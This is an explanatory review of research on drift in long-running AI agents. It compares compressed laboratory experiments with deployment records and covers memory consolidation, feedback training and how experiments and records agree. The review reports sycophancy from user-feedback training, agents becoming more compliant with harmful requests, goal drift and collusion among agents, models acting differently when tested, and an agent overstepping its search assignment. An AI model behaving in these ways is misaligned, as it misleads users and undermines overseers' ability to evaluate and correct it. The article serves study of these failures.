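# Checking compressed drift experiments against long-running AI agent deployments

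## Why short experiments on AI drift need checking against long deployments

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, sending email, placing orders or editing files, over many steps and with little supervision. Companies and researchers now leave agents running for weeks or months, and over that time an agent can drift. Drift is a lasting change in an agent's goals, values or habits that builds up during use and that nobody asked for. Waiting months to see whether an agent drifts is slow and expensive, so researchers often feed it the equivalent of those months in a few hours or days. The results may not predict what happens in real use, and until recently almost nobody could check, because few agents had run long enough to leave a record.

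### How an agent remembers

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it keeps nothing between conversations, and its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, don't change with use. The rest of an agent is its scaffold, the software that gives the model prompts, tools and memory.

The AI Village is a public project in which more than 15 agents share a group chat and pursue goals such as organising an event. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the simple loop that runs each agent. A server sends the model a prompt with a description of its situation, the agent's own notes and the latest events. The model replies with an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and sends the next prompt.

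The agent keeps notes because a model can take in only so much text at once. After every 40 actions or so, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down whatever it should keep from the current session, adds the entry to the agent's memory and starts a new session. When the memory grows too long, the agent has to shorten it. Rewriting recent experience into shorter notes to read later is called memory consolidation, and some information is lost in the process. Binksmith mentions that an agent will sometimes stop recording that it has a Twitter account and never tweet again. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) lists a less visible loss, called smoothing, among the risks of consolidation. The general rule survives the rewriting, but the exceptions to it disappear.

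*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent "always-on" if its behaviour depends on material stored before the current prompt, even if the agent doesn't run continuously. Examples include a coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions for weeks and a support agent that carries one customer's case across many sessions. A tester can learn most of what there is to know about an agent that resets after each task by examining one task at a time, but an always-on agent may respond differently to the same prompt in March and in June.

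### Two routes by which use changes an agent

Memory-borne change happens through text that the agent accumulates and rereads, while the weights stay fixed. In an invented example, an agent answers email for a bicycle shop. In its first week a parcel arrives late, the agent waives the delivery fee, and the customer writes back delighted. The agent notes that it waived the fee for a late parcel and that the customer was pleased. Two weeks later a consolidation shortens the note to "waiving delivery fees makes customers happy". A later rewrite changes it to "waive delivery fees when customers complain", and by the second month anyone who complains about anything gets free delivery. The shop's owner never asked for this, and restoring the notes from the first week would end it.

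Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) name both problems in the shop in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*. Semantic drift occurs when repeated summarising distorts facts, as when the late parcel dropped out of the note. Procedural drift occurs when an agent reinforces a poor way of working. They also point out that such errors are worse than a wrong entry in a fixed database, which spoils one answer each time it is looked up, because an agent that rewrites its own memory carries the error into the next version.

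Training-borne change happens when a developer retrains a model on data from its use, which changes the weights. Suppose the company behind a homework assistant retrains it every month on students' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Students click thumbs-up slightly more often when the assistant praises their essays, so each round of training makes praise a little more likely. After the fourth round, the assistant calls weak essays excellent. Because this habit is in the weights and not in saved notes, wiping a student's history doesn't remove it, and a student who opened an account this morning gets the same flattery as one who joined a year ago.

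The clicks in this example act as a reward signal, a score used in training to make some responses more likely and others less likely. Training on reactions from a model's own users is called user-feedback training. Here it produced sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than accuracy or good judgment supports. Sycophancy can do much more harm than excessive compliments. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model, says the behaviour included validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

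Researchers who build self-improving agents make the same distinction. A table in *ENGRAM* (2026) sorts their methods by whether they update the acting model's weights or an external store of experience, skills and prompts, though some systems do both. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues found that agents became less safe by either route, whether they were retrained on their own output or only accumulated notes.

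Drift is easier to study in an agent's notes than in its weights. Notes are text, so a researcher can read them, date them, copy them and restore an old version. Tracing or deleting one particular update to the weights takes extra instrumentation, as Ding and colleagues observe. Drift also spreads differently by each route. Two copies of the bicycle-shop agent with different customers could develop opposite habits, while the homework assistant changes for every student on the day the company installs the retrained model.

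### Why laboratories compress time

A compressed experiment is a laboratory run that packs the interactions, memory updates or training updates of a long deployment into a much shorter time. One reason to use one is that long deployments are expensive. The AI Village, whose agents work four hours each weekday, costs roughly $10,000 a month in computing and infrastructure, according to Binksmith. That is about $120,000 a year, and it produces only one run. To test whether a memory rule caused a change, a researcher would need a second village without the rule, and several of each to make sure the difference wasn't due to chance.

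Models may also be retired before a long study ends. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the retirement dates of Claude models on the company's own platforms. Claude Opus 4.1 has the date 5 August 2025 in its name and was retired on 5 August 2026, so a year-long study that began on the first date would have ended the day the model was retired. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months. Anthropic lists the loss of models "for ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of retiring them. Models can leave consumer products even sooner. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that GPT-5 left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after its launch.

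A developer deciding whether to release a model to millions of people wants to know now how it will behave. A finding that arrives a year later is too late, because the model has been replaced by then. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the usual pre-release tests poorly predict behaviour even soon after launch. The tests cover too few uses and rely on prompts chosen to be difficult, and models often recognise them as tests. Drift adds a further problem. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) stress in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* that a test on day one cannot show how an agent's reliability will change, because its memory keeps changing even when its weights do not.

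### What an afternoon keeps of a month

If the bicycle shop receives 30 emails on each of 22 working days and the agent consolidates its notes every night, a month amounts to 660 emails and 22 consolidations. A script can generate the emails, send them one after another and trigger a consolidation after every 30 emails. At 15 seconds an email, a simulated month takes under three hours.

Zhu and colleagues work on this principle. Their software generates timelines of up to about 240 sessions, and at set points the experimenters question the agent about what it should remember. (They study lost and outdated facts, which they call aging. An agent that forgets a budget has not changed its goals, but the same rewriting of notes lies behind many cases of both.) They write the memory update as

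M<sub>t+1</sub> = U(M<sub>t</sub>, H<sub>t</sub>; θ)

where M<sub>t</sub> is the memory at session t, H<sub>t</sub> is the dialogue of that session, U is the procedure that writes the memory, and θ stands for its settings, including the model that does the writing. The equation has no clock in it. If it captured everything that matters, sessions a minute apart would leave the agent with the same kind of memory as sessions a day apart, and compression would cost nothing.

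So the case for compression is stronger than it may first appear. A compressed run can keep the model, the scaffold, the number and order of the sessions and every rewriting of the notes. But it tends to lose parts of H<sub>t</sub>, because a script written in advance leaves out how real people react to what the agent did last time. For example, when customers learn that complaining earns free delivery, more of them complain, which strengthens the agent's habit of giving it. Or the owner sees this in the accounts and stops it.

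Generated dialogue is also tidier than real dialogue. *DolphinBench* (2026), a test of agent memory, lists typical limitations. Its invented conversations may lack the range of writing styles, languages and habits found among real users, and its simulated apps do not reproduce service outages or changes that other people make in the middle of a task. Replaying real conversations helps with variety but does not fully capture users' reactions. Williams and colleagues, who replay real conversations and generate only the next reply, acknowledge that their method may miss how a user and a model adapt to each other.

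Some scaffolds do depend on how much time has passed. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, which ChatGPT's memory now depends on, that revises notes about a user as time passes, so that a trip planned for July becomes a trip taken in July. An experimenter who runs a year of such sessions in an afternoon also has to fake the dates consistently.

Compressed experiments on drift caused by training also lose something different, the real users. The clicks that shape a real product come from a very large number of people with their own reasons for clicking. A laboratory without those users has to find a substitute, such as a second model that plays the user and rates the replies, and the substitute's preferences then replace those of all the users.

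### Two questions, and the records that could answer them

Do compressed runs agree with records of agents that ran for months? And can a compressed run reproduce a shift that certainly happened, such as the turn towards sycophancy in GPT-4o in April 2025? Both questions call for a deployment record, meaning dated logs or reports of what a real system did over weeks or months of use. Four kinds are now available:

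- Agent villages are groups of agents that work alongside one another for months in a shared setting, as those in the AI Village have done every weekday since 1 April 2025.
- Agents that run businesses handle stock, prices and customers, and leave accounts that show how their decisions changed.
- Assistants with memory, such as ChatGPT, keep notes on hundreds of millions of users over periods that can run to years.
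- Companion apps offer a persistent character for friendship or romance, to which the same person may return daily.

There are good reasons to expect that the results of short experiments will sometimes differ from the records of long deployments. The experiments can overstate or understate drift.

An experiment may produce drift that no deployment shows, because researchers design stress tests to bring failures out and tend to keep the scenarios that do so. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) refined a set of 105 scenarios in which a stored trait, such as impatience or care with money, alters an agent's tool settings in a task where the trait is irrelevant. Across eight models, the settings got worse at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the stored memories were neutral. This is solid evidence that the failure exists, but it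 does not show how often a working agent would run into it, since the scenarios were not drawn at random from ordinary work. *Agent Drift* (2026) does estimate how common drift is, projecting from simulation that declining behaviour could affect nearly half of long-running agents and cut their task success by 42%. Without deployment records to compare against, readers cannot tell whether the true share is near half or much smaller.

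An experiment may also miss drift that occurs in deployments. Memory-borne drift can start from one odd incident, like the late parcel. If such an incident occurs once in 1,000 emails, a run of 660 emails has only about a 48% chance of including one, while a service that handles 100,000 emails will have about a hundred. Clean test conditions can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. In *Episodic-Semantic Memory Architecture for Long-Horizon Scientific Agents* (2026), a memory system could hold up to 14,000 isolated facts, or about 125,000 tokens (fragments of words), but its accuracy fell at around 40,000 tokens in workflows with more conversational noise. Those workflows were also simulated, so the gap between clean tests and real use could be wider.

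Tests miss some problems that appear in real use. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studies silent failures in one working agent system, some of which lasted for weeks. People reading the system's output found about 70% of them and automated tests found almost none, partly because a fault that a test caught early never became a silent failure. Most of these failures were software faults, not drift. Drift would, if anything, be harder for a test to catch, because each day's output looks much like the last. Some models can also tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the official release for that report. An agent using such a model could behave well throughout an experiment that simulates a year of use, but behave differently in deployment.

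Records of long deployments have faults too, so a mismatch with them does not necessarily mean the short experiment is wrong. Operators keep changing the systems they run. OpenAI altered the instructions behind GPT-5.2 Instant on 22 January 2026 to make it more conversational, then updated the model on 10 February to make its tone more measured. A user who kept a diary of ChatGPT's manner that winter would have recorded two real changes that were not drift. In the AI Village, any viewer could message the agents from April to August 2025, and some sent them on random errands, until the organisers closed the chat to outsiders. An agent that seemed more focused that autumn may have had fewer people interrupting it.

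## What compressed drift experiments do and what they find

Researchers who run compressed experiments measure time in different units, such as conversations, finished tasks, rounds of a game or tokens of text. To check a result against a deployment record, readers have to convert that unit into days or weeks, and the conversion rate they choose can change the prediction a great deal.

### Forgetting over 50 to 200 sessions

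Zhu and colleagues measure time in sessions. A standard timeline in their benchmark, AgingBench, has 50 dated conversations (about 122,000 tokens), and a long one has 200 (about 444,000 tokens). A program inserts facts about an invented user, such as a library membership number mentioned once in an early session, into ordinary chat. At ten checkpoints, the experimenters ask about those facts and score the replies against an answer key. They tested ten memory systems with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Running one combination of memory system and model through 18 timelines cost roughly $1 to $18 in model fees, so they could afford hundreds of runs.

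They sort the losses into four mechanisms:

- Compression aging occurs when the agent drops a fact while writing or shortening its notes. One memory system folds older sessions into a summary with a word limit. By session 50 it had lost 88% of the planted facts with GPT-4o-mini and 97% with the newer GPT-6-luna.
- Interference aging occurs when a fact is still in the store but similar entries crowd it out, such as an uncle's library number. With a plain search over the raw history, accuracy on intact facts fell by 37 percentage points between sessions 8 and 50 for both of those models.
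- Revision aging occurs when a fact changes and the agent answers with an outdated version. Depending on the memory system and model, this happened for between 4% and 87% of the facts that had changed.
- Maintenance aging occurs when an operator's change to the system destroys knowledge. In one test Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the notes up to session 30 and Claude Haiku 5.5 took over. The summary memory then lost 64 percentage points more of its stored facts than it did without the swap.

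Better models avoided some of this forgetting. At session 50, with the whole history in view, GPT-4o-mini answered 8% of the fact questions correctly and Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 97%. But with the summary memory, all five models in that comparison scored between 2% and 8%. If the same holds in deployments, the records of a company that upgrades its model but keeps a tight limit on the length of the notes should show little improvement in recall.

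Accuracy falls gradually when averaged over many timelines, but a single agent's record may look quite different. GPT-4o-mini kept a notebook on one invented user, and after session 24 it deleted 86 notes in one update, leaving five. In another run, the line naming the user's favourite cosmetics brand moved towards the end of a growing summary until the word limit cut it off, somewhere between sessions 30 and 35. That agent named the right brand at every checkpoint up to session 30 and at none from session 35 on, so its record would show a sudden failure rather than a slow decline.

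Sessions are hard to convert into calendar time. The 50-session timelines contain as much competing material as the 200-session ones, so an agent with a normal flow of conversation should forget less by its fiftieth session than these agents did. But direct questions, such as asking for a nutritionist's name, can make forgetting look milder than it would be in use, because agents did worse when they had to use a fact in a task, such as writing an email to "my nutritionist". Zhu and colleagues did not compare their curves with logs from working systems. They leave that for future work, along with testing whether the four mechanisms build up over weeks of real use.

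### Agents that learn from their own successes

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, directly measured what agents are willing to do, rather than what they forget. The agents' weights stay fixed, but they write short lessons after each task and look up the three most relevant lessons before starting a new one. The experimenters gave them only harmless tasks, roughly one per step, such as using a web forum or doing chores in a simulated house. Every 10 or 20 steps, they tested the agents on harmful requests and recorded the attack success rate, the share of those requests that led to unsafe behaviour.

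All seven models became less safe. On 100 harmful browser requests, GPT-4o's attack success rate rose from 37% to 51%, DeepSeek-V3.2's from 48% to 64% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 22%. Because a longer prompt can itself worsen a model's behaviour, Zhao and colleagues also replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. The rates were then 38%, 49% and 17%, all within one percentage point of where they had started, which shows that the content of the lessons did the damage. The lessons explained how to get things done, and the agents had no reason to write about when to refuse because their tasks had been harmless.

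The attack success rate rose early and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting point. A plausible explanation for the plateau, which the study does not test, is that the agent reads only three lessons at a time. Once its memory holds three relevant lessons, a new one can only replace one of the three it reads. Agents that read more lessons at once did become less safe.

The longest run fits this pattern less well. Over more than 800 steps, the attack success rate of an agent using the model Qwen3-32B rose from about 52% to just over 55%. Zhao and colleagues call this a continuing decline in safety. The difference is about 20 of the 657 test cases, in one run with one model, so we can't tell from it whether the curve is flat or slowly rising.

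The direction of drift also depends on what the agent encounters. When the experimenters mixed in 50 harmful tasks and let the agent store notes of its refusals, the attack success rate stayed much lower, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. A deployed agent that often receives abusive requests might therefore become too cautious, while one that only processes invoices might become too compliant. Zhao and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulated environments and did not compare the results with a real agent's history. They also did not study an attacker who plants bad lessons over many sessions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for such attacks.

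### Rewards that wear down a rule

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) expect a sharper change. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, first posted in October 2025, they propose that an agent follows its training until it has seen enough evidence that breaking a rule is beneficial, then switches to breaking it and doesn't switch back. Their experiments last only three to six rounds each.

In the first experiment, an agent solves mathematics problems either with a coding tool, which costs 0.7 units, or by unaided reasoning, which costs 0.2. A correct answer earns 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one, so the tool is worth using when the problem is hard. The agent works through r easy problems before the hard ones in round r, so even the last round includes only five easy problems.

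This changed how often the agents used the tool. Han and colleagues had trained one version of the small model Qwen3-4B with a bonus for using it. Over five rounds, that version's tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. GPT-4.1-mini's tool use fell less, from 58.6% to 47.1%.

These numbers are weak evidence for a tipping point. The specially trained version used the tool in 57%, 41%, 33%, 27%, 22% and 17% of cases, a decline that starts fast and then slows. Han and colleagues place the sharpest drop for the Qwen3 models between rounds 2 and 3, but in their table the largest drop comes a round or two earlier for all three versions of the model.

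A second experiment supports the idea better. Eight copies of the model Qwen3-8B each choose whether to collude. If enough of them do, the colluders' capital grows by 20%, and if too few do, it shrinks by 20%. Agents that stay out keep what they have. Each agent then sees what the others did. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion spread over the three rounds. When the game required six or eight, early failures often drove collusion close to zero. In one run that needed four, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to eight.

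This shows that the same model can end up in opposite states depending on early luck and on how many partners it needs. But the experimenters built a threshold into the payoffs, so a threshold in the behaviour is not surprising. Han and colleagues did not use deployment records to check whether real groups of agents face payoffs like these.

### Trading agents and inherited habits

Experiments on goal drift put an agent's assigned goal under direct pressure. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives first, and then exposed them to competing objectives. For example, an agent running a simulated investment fund was told to maximise profit, then received messages from stakeholders worried about pollution. They measured run length in tokens. The best agent, built on Claude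 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. As the text got longer, the models became more likely to continue patterns already in it, and this tendency correlated with drift.

The *Technical Report* (2025) on the same simulation distinguishes drift through action from drift through inaction. An agent drifts through action when it buys stocks that serve the wrong goal or hoards money it should invest. It drifts through inaction when it fails to sell stocks it bought for an earlier, temporary goal. The distinction matters when reading a deployment record because a log of actions doesn't show a failure to sell.

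Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models. They score drift at step t as

GD<sub>t</sub> = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S<sub>t</sub> − M<sub>t</sub>) / B<sub>t</sub>

where S<sub>t</sub> is the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal, M<sub>t</sub> is the money in stocks that don't, and B<sub>t</sub> is the total budget. An agent with everything in the right stocks scores 0, one with everything in the wrong stocks scores 1, and one with three quarters in the right stocks scores 0.25. The score describes the current portfolio, so an agent that corrects itself can return to zero.

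Over 30 steps under pressure, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models showed little or no drift. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models spend ten steps continuing a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure when they started fresh, continued the drift. Two other models usually recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across all the trading tests.

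Part of the drift came from inaction. In one test the agent had to cut emissions for 32 steps and then return to maximising profit. Models that took over from GPT-4o-mini ten steps after the switch back to profit mostly invested new money correctly, but they failed to sell the green stocks already in the portfolio. A model can also carry over behaviour from its own earlier steps. When the experimenters rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps to reverse the goal, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal.

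Effects were weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents sort patients by whether they have insurance. Most models recovered there after taking over a drifted history, and Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler task may explain this. Their agents also always chose between two clearly opposed goals, which real agents seldom do. Neither Menon's group nor Arike's checked its results against records of working agents. *ContextEcho* (2026) does provide related evidence from programming. It tests 23 models and finds that even leading ones can lose their usual assistant manner after reading a long coding session.

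If inherited drift occurs in deployments, it should be visible as soon as an operator replaces the model. An agent with a bad habit would keep it after the upgrade, even if the new model shows no such habit in tests that start without the agent's history. The effect may be smaller than in the trading simulation, where the new model read the full history. A deployed agent often passes on only consolidated notes, which may not preserve the habit.

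Steps alone don't seem to cause drift. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) assigned agents a side in a policy debate. Without input from other agents, every agent in the five models tested that way kept its side for 20 rounds. In discussion, agents using GPT-4.1 still stayed in separate camps, while those using the newer GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 gave up their assigned positions. These results come from one laboratory debate and were not compared with real discussions. They suggest that a compressed run in which no one disagrees with the agent could miss drift completely, however many rounds it has, and that newer models are not always steadier.

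### Where a 42% fall comes from

Abhishek Rath's *Agent Drift* reports the largest numbers in this literature, including the projected 42% fall in task success. Rath simulated 847 workflows in office automation, finance and compliance. Each workflow got a stability index, a weighted average of 12 measures such as how consistent the agents' answers are, which tools they use and how often a human has to step in. Rath then compared systems with an index above 0.85, which completed 87.3% of their tasks, with systems below 0.70, which completed 50.6%. The gap is 36.7 percentage points, which is 42% of the higher rate.

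The figure compares the most stable systems with the least stable ones and leaves out those in between, so it doesn't measure how much a typical agent declines. The comparison is also partly circular, because the index counts errors and human interventions, and both are likely to be more common when tasks fail. A group chosen for frequent human interventions would do badly on task success even if nothing had changed over time.

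The results also call for caution because they depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions. Rath modelled the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models and generated the labels for correct answers synthetically. The reported rates of decline also conflict. The index supposedly falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400, which adds up to a loss of 0.54 over those two stretches alone. Yet the component that declined fastest lost only 46% over 500 interactions, and the index, as an average of its components, cannot fall by more than that.

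It is also unclear how long the drift would take. Rath reports detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions and describes the simulated periods as equivalent to 3 to 18 months. The median workflow had 127 interactions. If these were spread evenly, the 73rd would fall in the eighth week of a 3-month period or the eleventh month of an 18-month period. The methods describe only simulation and the paper presents no deployment log, although the limitations section mentions data from financial services and observation windows of up to 18 months, which suggest field evidence. The 42% figure is best read as a scenario that records from a real deployment might support or rule out.

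### What each curve would look like in a long record

The experiments predict different histories for an agent that runs for half a year.

| Shape of the curve | Experiment | What a record of several months should show |
|---|---|---|
| Early jump, then plateau | Zhao and colleagues, lessons from harmless tasks | Most of the change in the first weeks, then a flat line at a less safe level |
| Gradual decline | Zhu and colleagues, averaged over many timelines | Somewhat worse recall each month, with sudden losses in single agents |
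| Accelerating decline | *Agent Drift*, simulated workflows | Larger losses in later months than in earlier ones |
| Threshold | Han and colleagues, collusion game | Groups that settle near no collusion or near full collusion, with few in between |
| Flat until a handover | Menon and colleagues, newer models in the trading simulation | Little drift in a fresh start, but an old model's habits surviving its replacement |

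Some experiments don't track drift over time. Dabas and colleagues, for example, compare biased memories with neutral ones at a single moment, so their result predicts how two agents will differ but not how either will change.

The early jump is the easiest shape to miss. Suppose an agent handles 20 tasks each working day. The longest household run in Zhao and colleagues' main experiments had 269 tasks. This agent would finish that many in under three weeks, and most of the rise in unsafe behaviour would come near the start. If its operator began keeping logs in the second month, the logs would show a flat line. An analyst could easily report that the agent had not drifted, although it had become less safe before logging began.

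A long record would make it much easier than in the laboratory to distinguish a plateau from a slow rise. The same agent would complete about 2,600 tasks in six months. If its attack success rate kept rising by three points every 800 tasks, as in the longest run, it would rise by about ten points, which is far easier to detect than a three-point rise.

Identifying a threshold requires records from several villages, because a jump from little collusion to a lot in a single village could have many causes, including a new model or a changed instruction. Averaging the records can hide the pattern. If half the villages collude constantly and half never do, the average is 50%, which describes none of them. Only the separate histories would show the split, and they would need to start early enough to include the first few successes or failures.

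## What would count as agreement between an experiment and a record

To test a compressed experiment, researchers start it with the same model, scaffold, notes and kind of work that a real deployment started with. They then convert the experiment's sessions or tasks into days and compare the result with the record of what the deployed agent did afterward. This comparison is difficult because an experiment can match the record in one respect but not in another.

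### Five grades of agreement

Suppose researchers test the bicycle-shop agent this way, with one consolidation in the laboratory standing for one working day. They count how often the agent gives free delivery to complaining customers who aren't entitled to it. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Grade | What a match would look like | What it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Undeserved free deliveries become more common in the laboratory and in the shop | Watching for this behaviour after release |
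| Same ranking | Three models come out in the same order in the laboratory as in real shops | Choosing between models or memory rules |
| Same rate | After a month, the agent gives way to 6% of complaints in the laboratory and 7% in the shop | Deciding whether the losses are tolerable |
| Same timing | The rise starts after 10 consolidations in the laboratory and around the 10th working day in the shop | Scheduling audits before the rise |
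| Same cause | Restoring the first week's notes ends the habit in both places | Choosing a remedy, or predicting how a changed system would behave |

The grades get stricter down the table, but an experiment can meet a stricter grade without meeting the easier ones above it. For example, when two models have nearly equal rates, an experiment can predict both rates closely and still rank the models in the wrong order.

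Medical researchers sometimes use patients' records to imitate a randomised trial, then compare their estimate with the trial's result. The review *Target trial emulation in oncology* applied two criteria for agreement to 21 such imitations. The first was that the estimate fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval, and the second was that both results lay clearly on the same side of "no effect". Nine imitations met both criteria, six met only the first, three met only the second, and three met neither. The number that agreed was therefore 15, 12 or 9, depending on whether agreement meant meeting the first criterion, the second or both. The nine that met both had reproduced a median of 80% of the original trial's entry conditions, against 52% for the rest. Drift researchers could usefully report a similar figure for how much of a deployment their experiment reproduces.

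An experiment can match a record on average and still get individual cases wrong. For *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) filmed an office for a week and used language models to simulate five of its regular occupants. The simulations that came closest to the real mix of activities also split the day into too many short episodes and made each person's days too similar. A drift experiment could likewise predict the correct average for 100 shops but misidentify which shops had a problem.

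Agreement on timing is the easiest kind to produce by accident, because any single event will match under some conversion between laboratory sessions and deployment time. If drift appears at session 20 in the laboratory and in week 10 of the deployment, an analyst can make the two match by declaring that two sessions equal one week. To test that conversion, the analyst needs a second event. If the laboratory agent changes again at session 50, the deployed agent should change again around week 25.

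### A realistic method can still be wrong

Economists faced a similar problem with job training. In the mid-1970s a US programme gave disadvantaged workers a job for 9 to 18 months. It chose randomly among qualified applicants, so comparing those chosen with those turned away gave a trustworthy benchmark. *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) made this comparison and found that the programme had raised yearly earnings by about $851 for women and $886 for men.

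LaLonde then set the rejected applicants aside and compared participants with people from national surveys, as economists usually had to. After he adjusted for every characteristic in the data, his estimates of the effect for men ranged from a loss of $1,228 to a gain of $1,466, depending on the comparison group.

Statistical checks did not reliably identify the good estimates. One survey group of women closely resembled the participants in background and earlier earnings and passed the same checks as the real control group, but using it gave an estimate about $2,100 too high. LaLonde also mentions an estimate of $870, only $19 from the benchmark, which few economists would have reported because its method failed the checks. Similarly, a compressed experiment could look realistic and give steady results yet be far from the true rate, or it could hit the right rate by accident.

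The analogy with LaLonde is limited because his benchmark was a randomised trial, which was more reliable than the methods he tested against it. In drift research, the laboratory experiment has the random assignment and controls, while the benchmark is a record of one uncontrolled history. If the two disagree, the error may be in the record. LaLonde's benchmark also had hundreds of people in each group, whereas most deployments happen only once.

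### Hindcasts, blinded forecasts and tuning

A hindcast runs a method on conditions from before a known event to see whether the method produces that event. An outcome-blinded forecast is a prediction fixed before any of the forecasters has seen the result, though the event may already have happened. OpenAI made such forecasts for GPT-5.4.

Hindcasts take less work because the record already exists, but they let the experimenter adjust the setup until it fits. A simulated bicycle shop has many settings, such as how grateful the customers are, how short the notes must be and how large a change counts as drift. Ten settings with two options each give 1,024 versions of the experiment. If each version had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of reproducing the known event by luck, about ten would reproduce it. An honest experimenter could end up with one of those ten by looking for bugs only until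 the result matches the record.

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, show how much tuning can change a comparison. They scanned a room, built a virtual copy of it, and tested nine navigation programs in both, with three layouts of cardboard obstacles. The real runs took 40.5 hours and the simulated ones took under a minute. Across the nine programs, success in the simulator correlated at only 0.18 with success in the room, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none. Almost every program did very well in simulation, partly because the virtual robot slid along walls after hitting them and so found shortcuts, while the real robot stopped when it hit a wall.

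They then tried the simulator with sliding on and off, each at 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements, and looked for the settings with the highest correlation. The correlation for success rose to 0.844. On a related score that also rewards short paths, the number of program pairs in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5 out of 36.

Part of this gain is surely real, because turning off sliding makes the simulator more like the room. But the best setting also left out movement errors, which real robots make. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of those errors was inaccurate. They also calculated the 0.844 correlation on the same nine programs and the same room that they used to choose the settings. Testing in a second room would have shown how much of the improvement carried over. A high correlation also doesn't show that the simulated success rates are right, because the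 correlation would be 1 even if every program succeeded exactly half as often in reality as in simulation.

Robot navigation is easier to test than drift. The robot kept no knowledge from one run to the next, so the team could repeat a route under the same conditions. Drift consists of what an agent carries over, and nobody can rerun a month of deployment with the same customers. Unlike the cardboard boxes in the robot tests, customers can also learn from how the agent responds, for example that complaining earns free delivery.

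One remedy for tuning is to freeze the settings and the analysis before collecting results. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) saved their plan under a digital signature that would reveal later changes. The plan listed four predictions, the expected direction of each, a minimum effect of five percentage points and the rules for excluding data. Two of the four predictions passed. A frozen plan also lets readers see departures from it. Goyal and Ray at first used a different statistical test from the planned one, then ran the planned test as well and reached the same decisions.

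Another remedy is to hold some records back. With records from six shops, researchers could tune their experiment to match two, freeze it, and predict the other four. If the fit is good on the first two shops and poor on the rest, the tuning has captured quirks of those two.

Knowledge of the outcome may also leak into a hindcast through the language models used to play users or judge replies. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that a model tested on past events may recall the outcome from its training data instead of working it out. A model trained after spring 2025 may well have been trained on accounts of GPT-4o's sycophancy, and could reproduce them when playing a user in a hindcast of that episode. Using models trained before the event would avoid this, if any suitable ones are still available.

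### Records in which nothing shifted

The choice of records can also make the outcome predictable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that tests built from news reports favour events that occurred, because newspapers seldom report that something unsurprisingly failed to happen. Deployment records probably have the same bias. A company may publish an account of a model that became sycophantic, but it has little reason to publish one about a model whose behaviour stayed the same. An experiment that always produces drift would therefore score very well against a collection of famous failures.

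Researchers therefore need control records from deployments where the behaviour was measured throughout and did not shift. The experiment should also show no shift when run under those conditions. Economists use placebo tests for the same purpose, applying a method where the true effect should be zero. In *LaLonde (1986) after Nearly Four Decades*, Imbens and Xu (2024) call such validation exercises essential and say that testing how well a model fits the data is not enough.

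A result that shows no drift needs its own check, because a broken experiment can also show none. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes a simulated database that always listed the most compliant records first. When an agent widened its search beyond its assignment, it still received only acceptable records, so the experimenters could not have seen it overstep. The team found this fault by looking for ways the setup might be protecting the agent, not through a failing test. Because of this and three other silent faults, they invalidated six pilot runs and discarded 45 more. A simple safeguard is to plant a bad habit in the agent's notes and confirm that the experiment detects it.

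### How much a few records can show

A few correct predictions are weak evidence. Guessing "up" or "down" by coin toss gets three directions out of three right 1 time in 8, and five out of five 1 time in 32. Guessing can do better when one direction is more common. If the behaviours under study rise in 80% of deployments, always answering "up" gets three out of three right about half the time (0.8<sup>3</sup> = 0.51).

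Rankings are harder to guess than directions. Three models can be ranked in 6 orders and five models in 120, so a correct ranking of five models is much stronger evidence than five correct directions, provided the gaps between the models are larger than the measurement error.
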